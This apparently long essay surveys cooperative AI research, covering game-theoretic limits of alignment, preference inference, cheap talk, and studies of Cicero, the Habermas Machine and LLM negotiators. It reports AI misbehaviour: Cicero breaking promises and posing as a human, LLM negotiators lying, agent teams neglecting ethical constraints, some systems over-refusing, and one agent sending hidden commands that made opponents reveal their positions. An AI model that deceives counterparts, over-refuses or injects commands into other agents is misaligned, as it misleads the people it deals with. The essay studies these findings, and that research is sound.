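Sourbut and colleagues prove that any one of these measures can take any value from 0 to 1 while the other three stay fixed. So we can't infer anything about how well agents will cooperate from the fact that each is under perfect control.

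They also prove that the resulting loss can be almost as large as one likes, even in a game with two players, two moves each and only one equilibrium. The builders' game can be adjusted to show this. Let mutual truthfulness pay 1 and mutual exaggeration 0, as before, but let a lone exaggerator get 1 + d and the victim −d, where d is a positive number. Exaggerating is always better by d, so both assistants do it, and the average payoff is 0 when it could have been 1. Sourbut and colleagues compare such a loss with the distance between two extremes: the average if each player could somehow get their favourite outcome at once (here 1 + d), and the average if each got their worst (−d). That distance is 1 + 2d, so the share lost is

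1 / (1 + 2d).

In the original game, d is 0.5 and the share is one half. If d is 0.01, the share is 98%, so a very small temptation can destroy nearly all the value at stake. The theorem shows that such games exist, but not how often assistants will face them.

Perfectly aligned agents that cooperate perfectly can also miss the outcome with the highest total benefit for their principals. Suppose that plan X gives the first assistant's owner 3 and the second's 1, while plan Y gives them 2 and 4. Y has the higher total, 6 against 4. Now suppose the first assistant has exactly its owner's preferences but counts each gain at ten times its size. The assistants' own total is then 31 for X and 24 for Y, so if they work together to maximise it, they choose X. Sourbut and colleagues show that perfect alignment and cooperation guarantee an outcome that nobody can improve without hurting someone, but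 not the highest total. For that, all the agents have to scale their principals' gains in the same way, which aligning each agent separately doesn't ensure.

Their main theorem puts a limit on the principals' loss:

ŵ⋆ − ŵ(σ) ≤ (4K/n) Σᵢ m̂ⁱ(1 − IAⁱ) + r*[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀)] + R(σ).

The left side is the gap between the best average payoff the n principals could have had and the one they get. The first term on the right comes from differences between the agents' preferences and their principals' (IAⁱ is 1 when they match). The term w₀ − w_ε is what the agents may lose through individual mistakes, and (1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀) is what they lose by cooperating imperfectly. R is a remainder that can disappear when the agents' scales match, and the other symbols adjust for the size of the payoffs. The formula separates these sources of failure, so improving alignment alone, which is the first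 term, leaves the others in place.

To check this, Sourbut and colleagues generated small random games, usually holding three measures at 0.9 and varying the fourth. The principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attributed to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. They also found alignment easier to estimate from data, because judging capability requires seeing the agents act both alone and together. Random games are weak evidence about which failure will matter most in practice, and real principals can intervene or share an agent. Still, the results are evidence against treating cooperation as a mere consequence of good alignment.

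### Where the boundary gives way

Assistance games are a method of alignment, because the machine is supposed to learn and serve a person's goal, but they are also games of cooperation between two parties with different information. The 2020 paper discusses them as part of understanding, one of its four cooperative abilities, even though it puts alignment largely outside the field. Preference learning in general also belongs to both areas, since an assistant needs it to serve its owner and to bargain with somebody else. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) treats alignment itself as a coordination problem under partial information, with earlier alignment frameworks as special cases.

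In practice, alignment also involves more than loyalty. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) lists honesty and refusing harmful requests among the behaviours that alignment training instils. Two assistants that refused to lie for their owners would solve the builders' problem, even if nobody had worked on bargaining. But this solution lasts only as long as neither builder can get an assistant that will lie.

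We also can't assume that an AI system will be perfectly loyal to the person it represents. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested 13 frontier AI systems that had to represent one person while another pushed back. It argues that the usual aim of helping whoever is speaking becomes a fault when the speaker is on the other side. Some of the systems refused too much. Better instructions and further training could reduce either leaks of private information or refusals, but reducing one increased the other. An assistant that refuses too readily may protect its owner's secrets and still negotiate poorly, so the vertical problem of alignment and the horizontal problem of cooperation are difficult to solve separately.

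Agents can also work together badly when they all serve the same principal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explains that agents with a common goal may each perform well alone but choose incompatible strategies. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks set in an AI consultancy and an AI software team. The teams achieved more of the business goals but followed the specifications for ethical behaviour less closely. Agents that worked on a narrow part of a problem overlooked the ethical constraints on the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

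The experiment involved no rival principals, so this failure does not clearly fit the agenda's distinction. However, the experiment does not show that perfectly aligned agents would go wrong. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) concedes a similar limit in the studies it cites on group behaviour, none of which establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Shen and colleagues do show that testing one agent is a poor guide to how a team of agents will behave.

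Other work would drop the distinction between alignment and cooperation. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) counts the presence of several principals as part of value alignment, which it calls inherently multi-agent. There is a good case for this when one machine serves many people, because nobody can align it without deciding how to weigh their interests, a question the agenda calls horizontal. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) compares such a machine to a trustee, whom the law can require to treat several beneficiaries impartially.

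The distinction is more useful when each party has its own machine. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that work together, relies on it. If all the agents answer to one principal, that principal can settle a dispute. If they answer to independent principals, nobody has authority over all of them, so the principals must agree, follow a policy they accepted beforehand or turn to an arbiter.

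*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) rejects the alignment framing as "unhelpful" because it treats getting the objective right as the hard problem, when capable systems will have to operate among many others. That expectation about capable systems is reasonable, but their objectives still matter. If the builders' assistants pursued something other than the builders' interests, they could cooperate perfectly and still leave both builders worse off.

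Jonker instead questions the premise that preferences are given. People often form or change their goals while cooperating. For example, a builder who shares a crane with a neighbour for a year may come to care about the neighbour's business, and an analysis that fixes everyone's payoffs at the start will miss this change.

The hardest case is a machine whose alignment has failed, leaving it with preferences that conflict with its principal's. The two may still be able to gain from a deal. The agenda defines its field as helping "individuals, humans and machines" to improve their joint welfare, which seems to include such a machine. But its account of horizontal coordination is about principals, and it leaves the misaligned machine to research on control. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) argues instead that safety should come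 from stable arrangements that give both humans and advanced machines reasons to keep cooperating.

There are two different reasons to take a machine's preferences into account. The first is practical, because the principal of a machine that is hard to control needs to know its preferences to predict what it will do. The second is moral, and applies only if the machine's welfare matters for its own sake. A principal could bargain with a misaligned machine for the first reason without accepting the second. But a researcher who wants to measure joint welfare has to decide whether to include the machine's payoff, and the agenda's definition isn't precise until someone does.

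## What must an agent understand about others in order to cooperate?

An agent trying to raise joint welfare usually has to guess what the other parties want, because it isn't told their payoffs. Dafoe and colleagues treat this as part of understanding. In their definition, an agent has understanding if it adequately takes into account the consequences of its actions, or what others will do and why.

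The definition of understanding includes behaviour that has adapted to what others do, through evolution or learning from reward, even without deliberate reasoning or explicit prediction. A sports team that trains until its players coordinate without thinking has understanding in this sense. A habit that suits one partner also counts, even if it fails with the next. The definition is therefore broader than theory of mind, the psychologists' term for understanding another's beliefs, goals and intentions.

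Dafoe and colleagues divide what an agent has to understand into the world, behaviour, preferences, and beliefs about beliefs. Even an agent on its own has to understand the world, but other agents can help because their actions reveal what they know. If the car ahead brakes for no visible reason, a driver can infer that something is on the road. The agenda's own example is an investor and an entrepreneur who each know something about a possible business but are too unsure to put money in. If they could pool what they know, they might find that the venture would benefit both.

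### An assurance game

A game in the agenda shows how ignorance of another's preferences can prevent an outcome that both players want. Two researchers, Row and Column, each choose between problem C and problem D. Column prefers C whatever Row does, and would like Row to choose it too. Row is happy with either problem as long as they work on the same one. Row's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

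| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Row plays D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column gets 0 from D whatever Row does, and C gives Column 1 if Row plays C and 0.5 if Row plays D. Column will therefore play C, and Row will too if Row knows Column's payoffs. (C, C) is the only equilibrium, and no outcome is better for either player.

Now suppose Row doesn't know Column's payoffs and thinks Column will play C with probability p. Row expects p − 0.1(1 − p) from playing C and 1 − p from playing D, so C is better only if

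p − 0.1(1 − p) > 1 − p, which means p > 1.1/2.1 ≈ 52%.

If Row has no idea which problem Column prefers, it might put p at 50%. Row then expects 0.45 from C and 0.5 from D, so it plays D. Column plays C as always, so Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5. Both could have had 1. Neither player was greedy, and Row's choice was reasonable given what it believed.

This is an easy case, because Row only has to learn one fact about Column. In the Stag Hunt, each hunter can know the other's payoffs exactly and still not know whether the other will go after the stag.

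### Learning what others want

Row could also try to predict Column from past behaviour and ignore the reasons for it. Dafoe and colleagues accept that agents who know each other's strategies well enough need nothing more to find and sustain cooperation. (Tit-for-tat works partly because it is easy to understand.) But a strategy covers every situation that might arise, and an observer sees only the moves actually made. Past behaviour is also a better guide to maintaining an arrangement than to starting a new one. Two firms that have always undercut each other have no record of how either would behave under a truce. Agents therefore often benefit from asking what causes the behaviour, which usually means asking about preferences.

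AI researchers can learn people's preferences by asking them to compare two options or demonstrate a task. Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function that would make a person's observed choices sensible. It requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. A driver who takes the long way home may enjoy the view or may not know the shortcut, and the route alone doesn't show which. People may also be unable to say what they want, and someone whose interests conflict with the observer's has a reason to mislead.

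In *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (2021), Jesse Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group concerned with AI conflict and extreme suffering, explained why this is worse between strategic agents. Clifton used the ultimatum game, in which a Proposer offers to split a sum of money and a Responder accepts or rejects. If the Responder rejects, both get nothing. In Rohin Shah's retelling, the sum is $10, and a Responder has rejected every offer below $4. This Responder may be building a reputation to get better offers later, or may be committed to refusing unfair deals regardless of any future benefit.

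In Clifton's model, F is how much the Responder dislikes an unfair split and I is what the Responder expects to gain later by refusing one. The Responder accepts an unfair offer s only if s − F > I, or in other words if

s > F + I.

The Responder's choices depend only on the sum of F and I. Suppose a committed Responder has F = $3.50 and I = $0.50, while a reputation-builder has F = $0.50 and I = $3.50. Both refuse any offer below $4, so a Proposer could not tell them apart no matter how many such games it watched.

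The difference matters if they then play one final game, after which a reputation has no use. Only F counts, so the reputation-builder would accept $1 and the committed Responder would not. Either would accept $4, which leaves the Proposer with $6. An offer of $1 leaves the Proposer with $9 if the Responder is a reputation-builder, but both players get nothing if the Responder is committed. A Proposer who cares only about the average payoff will therefore offer $1 if the chance of facing a reputation-builder is above 6/9, or two thirds. In Clifton's version, which used smaller values of F and I, a Proposer who was 90% sure of the wrong explanation made an offer that the Responder refused.

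In the assurance game, Row's ignorance was enough to prevent cooperation. Here, a Proposer who doesn't know which explanation is right and gives each a 50% chance will still offer $4 and get a deal. The problem is confidence in the wrong explanation, which more data of the same kind won't reduce.

A Proposer might be able to tell the two explanations apart after seeing the Responder play an anonymous ultimatum game, which behavioural scientists use so that players have no reputation to build. But a Responder who gains from looking committed has good reason to avoid such a test, or to act tough in it. Clifton adds that there is more to model when others are modelling you, so more explanations fit the same facts. He recommends choosing an agent's starting beliefs carefully and making sure it can consider several explanations at once. In an overview for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he gives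 this ambiguity as one reason why even highly intelligent agents might hold very different beliefs about each other. That seems right, though the example cannot show how often such differences would be large enough to prevent a deal.

### Beliefs about beliefs

The Proposer needs a belief about the Responder, who may in turn have beliefs about what future Proposers will think. Dafoe and colleagues call these recursive beliefs, and cite evidence that people can follow at least seven levels. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on to a high enough level. People accept a banknote because they expect others to accept it, so money depends on common knowledge.

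In some games, agents who are better at this cooperate less. Suppose two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly three times, with the payoffs given earlier, and care only about their own totals. Both defect in round 3 because there are no later rounds to influence. In round 2, Row might cooperate in the hope that Column will cooperate in round 3. But if Row knows that Column also knows that round 3 is the last, Row expects Column to defect then, and so defects in round 2. To defect in round 1 for the same reason, Row has to know that Column knows that Row knows when the game ends. Each earlier round requires one more level of belief. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

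In a game of 100 rounds, the argument for defecting in every round needs 100 levels of reasoning about the other player. Players who can manage all 100 will defect from the start and get 0, whereas steady cooperation would have given them 100 points each. If they can manage only seven levels, the argument rules out cooperation only in the last seven rounds, and they could still cooperate in the first 93.

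The agenda also mentions experiments in which people contributed more to a common pot when they had to decide quickly, which suggests that many people become more selfish when they have time to think. None of this makes shallow reasoning a good design for an agent, because an agent that can anticipate the last round can easily exploit one that can't.

### Agents that had only met themselves

The agenda warns about machines that work well only with certain partners, and cites an experiment with the video game Overcooked as support. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) starts from the success of self-play, in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself. In a zero-sum game, an unexpected mistake by a human opponent can only help the program. In one of the paper's illustrations, a program that plans for the human's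 best reply would get 3 points against it, but gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In a game with a shared score, a program that plans for a perfect partner would get 8 points with one, but gets 1 when the human makes a mistake.

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked for the experiment. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it, and each soup earns a reward of 20. The game had five kitchens, including one so cramped that the cooks easily collide and one in which neither can make a soup alone. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained networks to imitate the players. They used one imitator to train an agent and kept another, trained on different recordings, to stand in for a human partner in tests.

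The agents trained by self-play and those trained with a population of other learning agents did very well with themselves and far worse with the stand-in. The agent trained with the imitator did much better with the stand-in. The researchers also recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitator beat the others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and p < 0.01 against population training).

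The failures were often simple. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents had learned to use only one, so the agent waited there for a soup while the person filled the other pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agent expected movement in one direction and kept colliding with people until they gave way. The gap was smaller with real people than with the stand-in, and Carroll and colleagues guess that this is because people learned the agent's habits and worked around them, which the agent could not do in return.

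Carroll and colleagues also considered whether training with imitators made agents more robust only because imitators behave more erratically than trained agents, and so expose their partners to more situations. They thought this unlikely, partly because population training should have had the same benefit and didn't. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) later found strong support for this explanation. They trained agents on additional situations that an unfamiliar partner might create, and concluded that failures with new partners in Overcooked came largely from too little variety in training. They judged the game unsuitable as a test of coordination with strangers and built a harder version, in which variety alone was not enough.

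The original result is still a warning that an agent's excellent score with copies of itself is a poor guide to how it will do with people. It is much weaker evidence that the agents lacked a model of human behaviour. Saying that an agent understands its partner is a weak claim under the agenda's broad definition, which includes an agent that has merely seen enough situations to cope with a new partner.

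### Can language models predict the other side?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they start with information about human behaviour that the self-play agents lacked. Two studies from 2026 give the best evidence on the separate question of whether they can predict what a particular opponent will do next.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had 2,099 language-model agents and 251 people play two games against computer programs. In rock-paper-scissors, they played 40 rounds at a time against programs that reasoned about the player at three different depths. GPT-5 outscored people at every depth. As the programs grew more sophisticated, GPT-5 did better and people did slightly worse. In the other game, where an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect, GPT-5 earned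 about as much as people.

Sohail and colleagues also told some weaker models to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. All of them earned more, but only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than chance. The models probably earned more partly because the instruction led them to vary their moves. Without it, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 shirked in at least 95% of rounds, a pattern the employer could easily predict and exploit.

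A good score is therefore poor evidence of understanding, and *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) describes a test designed to separate the two. The game is hide-and-seek with two hiding places, which has the same payoffs as Matching Pennies. Some opponents were programs that form explicit beliefs about the other player and update them after each round, so the researchers could look up exactly what these opponents believed and how likely they were to choose each place.

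Researchers gave GPT-5.4 records of past rounds and asked it to estimate the opponent's belief, predict the next move and choose a reply. It chose the best reply in 66.7% of 54 decisions, compared with about half by guessing. When the researchers replaced its estimate with the opponent's true belief, the figure rose to 96.3%. GPT-5.4 also calculated the opponent's next move almost perfectly when given the opponent's exact rules. It could use information about the opponent but had trouble inferring it from the opponent's behaviour.

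In a separate test on 24 matches, the model's estimates of the opponent's belief were less accurate than a constant answer of 50%. The mean squared error was 0.027 for the model and 0.013 for the constant answer, or typical errors of about 16 and 11 percentage points. The constant answer was hard to beat because the opponents' beliefs stayed fairly close to 50%. The samples were also small, and the game was very simple. Still, this study provides stronger evidence about understanding than the other, because Xie and colleagues could check the model's estimates against the truth. Sohail and colleagues had to infer how GPT-5 reasoned from its choices, and different ways of reasoning can lead to the same choices.

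Researchers also disagree on whether language models adapt during a game. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that models reason to a fixed depth that depends on their size, and do not update their beliefs between rounds. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's results at rock-paper-scissors, though the games differed. Teo also found no real backward induction. If the argument about the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is right, its absence might help two such models cooperate.

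A more basic problem with using these studies to judge cooperative ability is that rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek are zero-sum games, which "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" called for researchers to move away from. An opponent in hide-and-seek gains by being unpredictable. A model might understand partners better than these results suggest, since partners often gain by being easy to predict.

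An agent might also understand others and still not cooperate. In the game *Bach or Stravinsky*, two people want to go to the same concert but prefer different composers, and one fair solution is to take turns. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4, now an old model, could predict when asked that its partner would alternate, but it did not act on the prediction. This failure was the reverse of GPT-5.4's.

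## How can communication help when interests partly conflict?

Dafoe and colleagues use the Stag Hunt, in which neither hunter can be sure what the other will do, to show what talking can add to understanding. They give the game these payoffs:

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row hunts stag | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| Row hunts hare | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

The game has an equilibrium in which both hunt stag and another in which both hunt hare. If Row thinks Column will hunt stag with probability p, Row expects p − 1.2(1 − p) from hunting stag and 0 from hunting hare. Stag is therefore better only if

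p > 1.2/2.2 ≈ 55%.

A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so puts p at 50%, will hunt hare. The other hunter is in the same position, so both hunt hare.

Now suppose Row says "stag" before they set out. If Column believes it, Column's best choice is to hunt stag, which makes stag Row's best choice too. Game theorists call this kind of announcement self-committing, because if others believe the speaker, the speaker has a reason to follow through. The announcement doesn't change the payoffs or bind Row, but it can move both hunters to the better equilibrium.

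This works partly because Row gets 0 from hunting hare whatever Column does, so a Row who secretly plans to hunt hare gains nothing by lying. Suppose instead that hunting hare pays 0.5 when the other hunter is chasing the stag, because hares are then easier to catch. Row would now want Column to hunt stag whatever Row planned to do, and would say "stag" in either case. In Chicken, the players' interests openly conflict. Each driver can announce that they will drive straight on, but the other has a strong incentive to pretend not to hear.

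### What a message needs

The agenda divides the problems of communication into common ground, bandwidth and latency, teaching, and mixed motives. The first three arise even between agents who want the same thing.

Common ground is the background knowledge that both parties can take for granted, such as a vocabulary. It takes effort to build but makes every later message easier to convey, so how much is worth building depends on what the parties need to discuss. Scuba divers use a few hand signs that each have one precise meaning, while American Sign Language takes far longer to learn but is as open-ended as a spoken language. Dafoe and colleagues considered common ground between people and machines perhaps the greatest challenge in this area.

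Bandwidth is how much information a channel carries in a given time, and latency is the delay before a message arrives. Smoke signals can raise an alarm but would be useless for negotiating a contract. A message takes between 3 and 23 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so NASA gives its Perseverance rover general guidance and lets it navigate on its own. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process, and Washington and Moscow later installed a hotline.

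Teaching passes on a skill or a better way of communicating, as well as facts. Teaching is hard for machines to learn because nobody can judge a lesson until the student has learned from it, so the reward comes long after the teacher's choices. The agenda illustrates the potential benefit with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, which would be much more useful if people could learn directly from its inner workings.

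### When talk is cheap

When interests partly conflict, a listener who understands a message must still decide whether to believe it. Cheap talk is communication that is not binding and has no direct effect on payoffs. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information cheap talk can convey when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants a slightly different outcome. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) give the formulas for a simple case in *Truthful AI Advisors*.

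Suppose a mechanic inspects your car and sees how much work it needs, a number ω between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. You decide how much work to pay for and want to match ω. The mechanic wants you to choose ω + b, where b measures the conflict of interest. Your loss is the squared difference between your choice and ω, and the mechanic's loss is the squared difference between your choice and ω + b.

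Complete honesty can't last here, because if you believed every number, the mechanic would add b. If you expected that and subtracted b, the mechanic would add 2b, and so on.

A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose b is 0.12 and the mechanic says "small job" if ω is below 0.26 and "big job" otherwise. You then pay for 0.13 or 0.63, the midpoints of the two ranges. If ω is exactly 0.26, the mechanic would like you to choose 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both, and so has no preference between the messages. The mechanic prefers "small job" when ω is smaller and "big job" when it is larger, and so has no reason to lie.

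In general, each range has to be 4b longer than the one below it. With N ranges, the first has length

ℓ₁ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N,

and N is possible only if this is positive. For b = 0.12, two ranges give 0.26 and three give a negative number, so the mechanic can't credibly add "medium job".

| Conflict of interest (b) | Most ranges the speaker can credibly distinguish |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.04 | 4 |
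| 0.08 | 3 |
| 0.12 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 |

With only one range, you learn nothing from the message, which game theorists call babbling. Talk becomes useless well before interests are completely opposed, since even at b = 0.25 you both want more work done on a car that needs more.

This hurts the mechanic too. If the mechanic always told the truth and you believed it, your average loss would be 0 and the mechanic's would be b², or about 0.014. When the mechanic says only "small job" or "big job", your loss rises to about 0.035 and the mechanic's to about 0.050. Both of you would gain if something could make the mechanic tell the truth, so this is a failure of cooperation in the agenda's sense.

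Language models reveal more than the mechanic does. Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight of them in the speaker's position, told them b and the payoffs, and collected more than 39,000 messages. Excluding one model that too often ignored the required format, the models revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the theory allows in equilibrium. They mostly reported the true number plus b. A listener who knows b can subtract it, so the exaggeration gains the speaker nothing. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

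By the calculation above, such openness benefits both sides, but it may be fragile. When the researchers told the models how many ranges the theory predicted, the reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages. They can therefore be strategically vague, and further training for profit might lead them to be. A listener who doesn't know b also can't subtract it.

### How to be believed

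A speaker can restore credibility with a costly signal, an action that wouldn't be worthwhile for someone who was bluffing. The agenda's example is a good grade in a hard course. Suppose an employer will pay a capable graduate 10 extra. Anyone can claim to be capable, so the employer can't rely on the claim alone. But if the effort of taking the course is equivalent to losing 4 for a capable student and 12 for a weaker one, the capable student gains 6 overall by taking it, while the weaker one would lose 2. Only the capable student takes it, so the employer can trust the grade as evidence of ability.

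The signal works only if the course takes more effort for one student than for the other. If the effort were 4 for both, both would take the course and the grade would not distinguish them. The effort is also wasted unless the course teaches something useful, so signalling can make cooperation possible but use up much of the gain.

Showing proof is often an easier way to be believed. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a party can withhold information but can't lie about it. The owner of a used car with a perfect service record will show it to buyers. Buyers will then suspect owners who show nothing, so the owner of the next-best car will show its record too, and so on. This is good for buyers, but people may refuse to cooperate if it means revealing all their medical or military information.

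Cryptography can reveal one fact and hide the rest, which Dafoe and colleagues call structured transparency. Secure multi-party computation, one cryptographic method, lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to each other. Suppose three hospitals have 12, 30 and 8 cases of a disease and want to know only the total. Each splits its number into three random-looking pieces, keeps one and sends one to each of the others.

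| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A's cases | 40 | −35 | 7 | 12 |
| Hospital B's cases | −21 | 60 | −9 | 30 |
| Hospital C's cases | 15 | 2 | −9 | 8 |
| Published sum | 34 | 27 | −11 | 50 |

Each hospital adds up the pieces it holds and publishes the sum. The three sums add up to 50, the correct total, but Hospital A can't tell how the other 38 cases divide between B and C. With more elaborate versions, a buyer and a seller could learn whether their price limits overlap without revealing either limit.

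The method protects secrets but doesn't prevent lying. If a hospital enters 20 instead of 12, no one will detect it. Cryptography is therefore most useful when people withhold information out of concern for privacy. When they would gain by lying, there must also be some check on what they enter, or rules that make honesty the better choice for them, which mechanism design studies.

### Signals that machines invent

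So far, the parties have shared a language. In research on emergent communication, agents start without one and develop it through training. In a typical set-up, one agent sees a red circle and sends one of a fixed set of meaningless symbols, and a second agent uses the symbol to try to pick the red circle out of several objects. Both earn a reward if the choice is right. The symbols are random at first, but after many rounds the agents have a shared code.

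Dafoe and colleagues report that agents had used invented codes to solve tasks from negotiation to social dilemmas, even with very little bandwidth. But the codes usually lacked two hallmarks of human language. One is compositionality, building the meaning of a phrase from its parts. English speakers who know "red circle" and "blue square" can understand "red square", but an invented code may use three unrelated symbols for these phrases. The other is Zipf's law, by which a language's most common word appears roughly twice as often as the second most common, three times as often as the third, and so on. Dafoe and colleagues conclude that invented codes might suit machines talking to each other, but that "much work remains to be done" before people could join in.

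Language models largely avoid this problem because their training text gives them a human vocabulary and much of the background knowledge behind it. This doesn't explain how an invented code could grow into something like English, but it makes the question less urgent for building machines that people can talk to.

The change is especially clear in automated negotiation. According to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), earlier systems worked in structured settings without language. A program might send a price and a delivery date in a fixed format, and its designers specified in advance how much weight to give each. Agents can now bargain over almost anything people can describe. But they can also make many more claims that nobody can check, so common ground has improved much faster than credibility.

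### Cicero

The game Diplomacy was an obvious test, since its players negotiate freely and nothing enforces their promises. Kraus's program Diplomat had negotiated with human players decades earlier. In 2022, Meta presented Cicero, which reached human-level play by combining a language model with a planning module that proposed joint actions.

Researchers disagree about how honest Cicero was. Meta had trained it to be honest and publicised the effort, but *AI Deception* (2023) argues that the training failed. In one game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. In another, playing France, it made a commitment that the paper says it never intended to keep. It also pretended to be a person with a girlfriend.

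In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. They translated the messages into a formal notation to separate talk about moves from the rest. Cicero consistently outplayed people, which the researchers attribute to its strategy. They found it weak at both deception and persuasion.

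These findings are compatible, because an agent can deceive people without being very good at it. A broken promise doesn't prove a lie, since a player may mean it and later see a better move. The attack on Russia is therefore weaker evidence of deception than the French case, though a partner who relies on the promise suffers either way. The more important result for the agenda is that Cicero won mainly without being a skilled communicator, so its victories are poor evidence of progress on communication.

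### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes an AI system that acts as a mediator, whereas the AI in Diplomacy was one of the competing players. The system, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, helps groups of people who disagree about a social or political issue.

Each participant first writes an opinion. The system drafts statements that the whole group might endorse, the participants criticise them, and the system revises them. The researchers trained the system on successive rounds of human data. They used people's responses to build a model that predicts approval, then aimed for statements the group would approve of most.

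Tessler and colleagues tested it with 5,734 participants, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, which didn't happen when people only shared their opinions. The researchers also found that the statements gave dissenting voices a prominent place, which is evidence that training the system for approval didn't make it side with the majority. The ratings for clarity and information suggest that it didn't produce empty phrases either.

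This is the better of the two results for the agenda, because the machine improved communication between people and had no stake in the outcome. However, the participants were discussing an issue, not dividing anything. If the statement determined who would pay a tax, they would have a reason to overstate their views to sway it, and the mediator would face the same problem as the mechanic's customer. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but asks what deliberation is for. It argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships involved, which implies that a group gets more from talking than a well-drafted statement.

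### Bargaining between language models

The strongest recent evidence on negotiation comes from *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), because the researchers knew the largest joint gain available in each negotiation and could compare the agents with people. They adapted exercises from a business school course and collected over 25,000 negotiations between language-model agents. Each side had private preferences, and the two sides could exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds. Unlike in Diplomacy, deals were binding once both sides accepted them.

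In one exercise, pairs negotiated a job offer with several terms, and both sides could gain by giving way on the terms that mattered less to them. The table shows how much of the possible joint gain each kind of pair achieved.

| Pair | Share of possible joint gain |
|---|---|
| Two GPT-5 agents | 96.0% |
| Two trained students | 87.4% |
| Two Claude Opus 4.5 agents | 80.0% |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash agents | 75.4% |

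When the researchers added modules for tracking the other side's preferences and planning each round, no model did significantly worse than the students. GPT-5 also bargained directly with students. It took 60.3% of the gain when they negotiated only over price, and neither side did significantly better in a second job negotiation. The 96% is less certain to carry over to other partners, because it comes from an agent dealing with a copy of itself, and scores of that kind were misleading in Overcooked.

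Zhu and colleagues also used language models to look for lies, and checked the results against human judges. The lie rate was about 11% for Grok 4 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23% when agents negotiated several terms and 50% when they negotiated only a price, which leaves little to discuss except costs and rival offers that the other side can't check. Agents that lied more than their opponents tended to get more, but the effect was small. A difference of one standard deviation was associated with about 1.9 percentage points of the gain. The receiving agents evidently did not discount claims as fully as the theory of cheap talk predicts.

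Other studies found more waste. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which simulated supply contracts, agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time but took about three rounds, while fully rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. After accounting for losses from delay, the agents kept 66.2% of the possible gain, compared with 96.4% for the rational benchmark. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues told agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this but did not reliably get better deals, and opening offers affected the result more than the parties' priorities did. GPT-4 similarly failed to act on its own correct prediction in Bach or Stravinsky.

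In cheap-talk theory, a listener can always ignore a message, but a language model may treat one as an instruction. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people to write instructions for agents, then had the agents negotiate about 120,000 times. The agent that claimed the most value for itself sent hidden commands that made its opponents reveal their bargaining positions, but it ranked in the bottom 4% for the impression it left on them. Friendly agents closed more deals but got less from each one. Assertive agents got more from each deal but reduced the joint gain.

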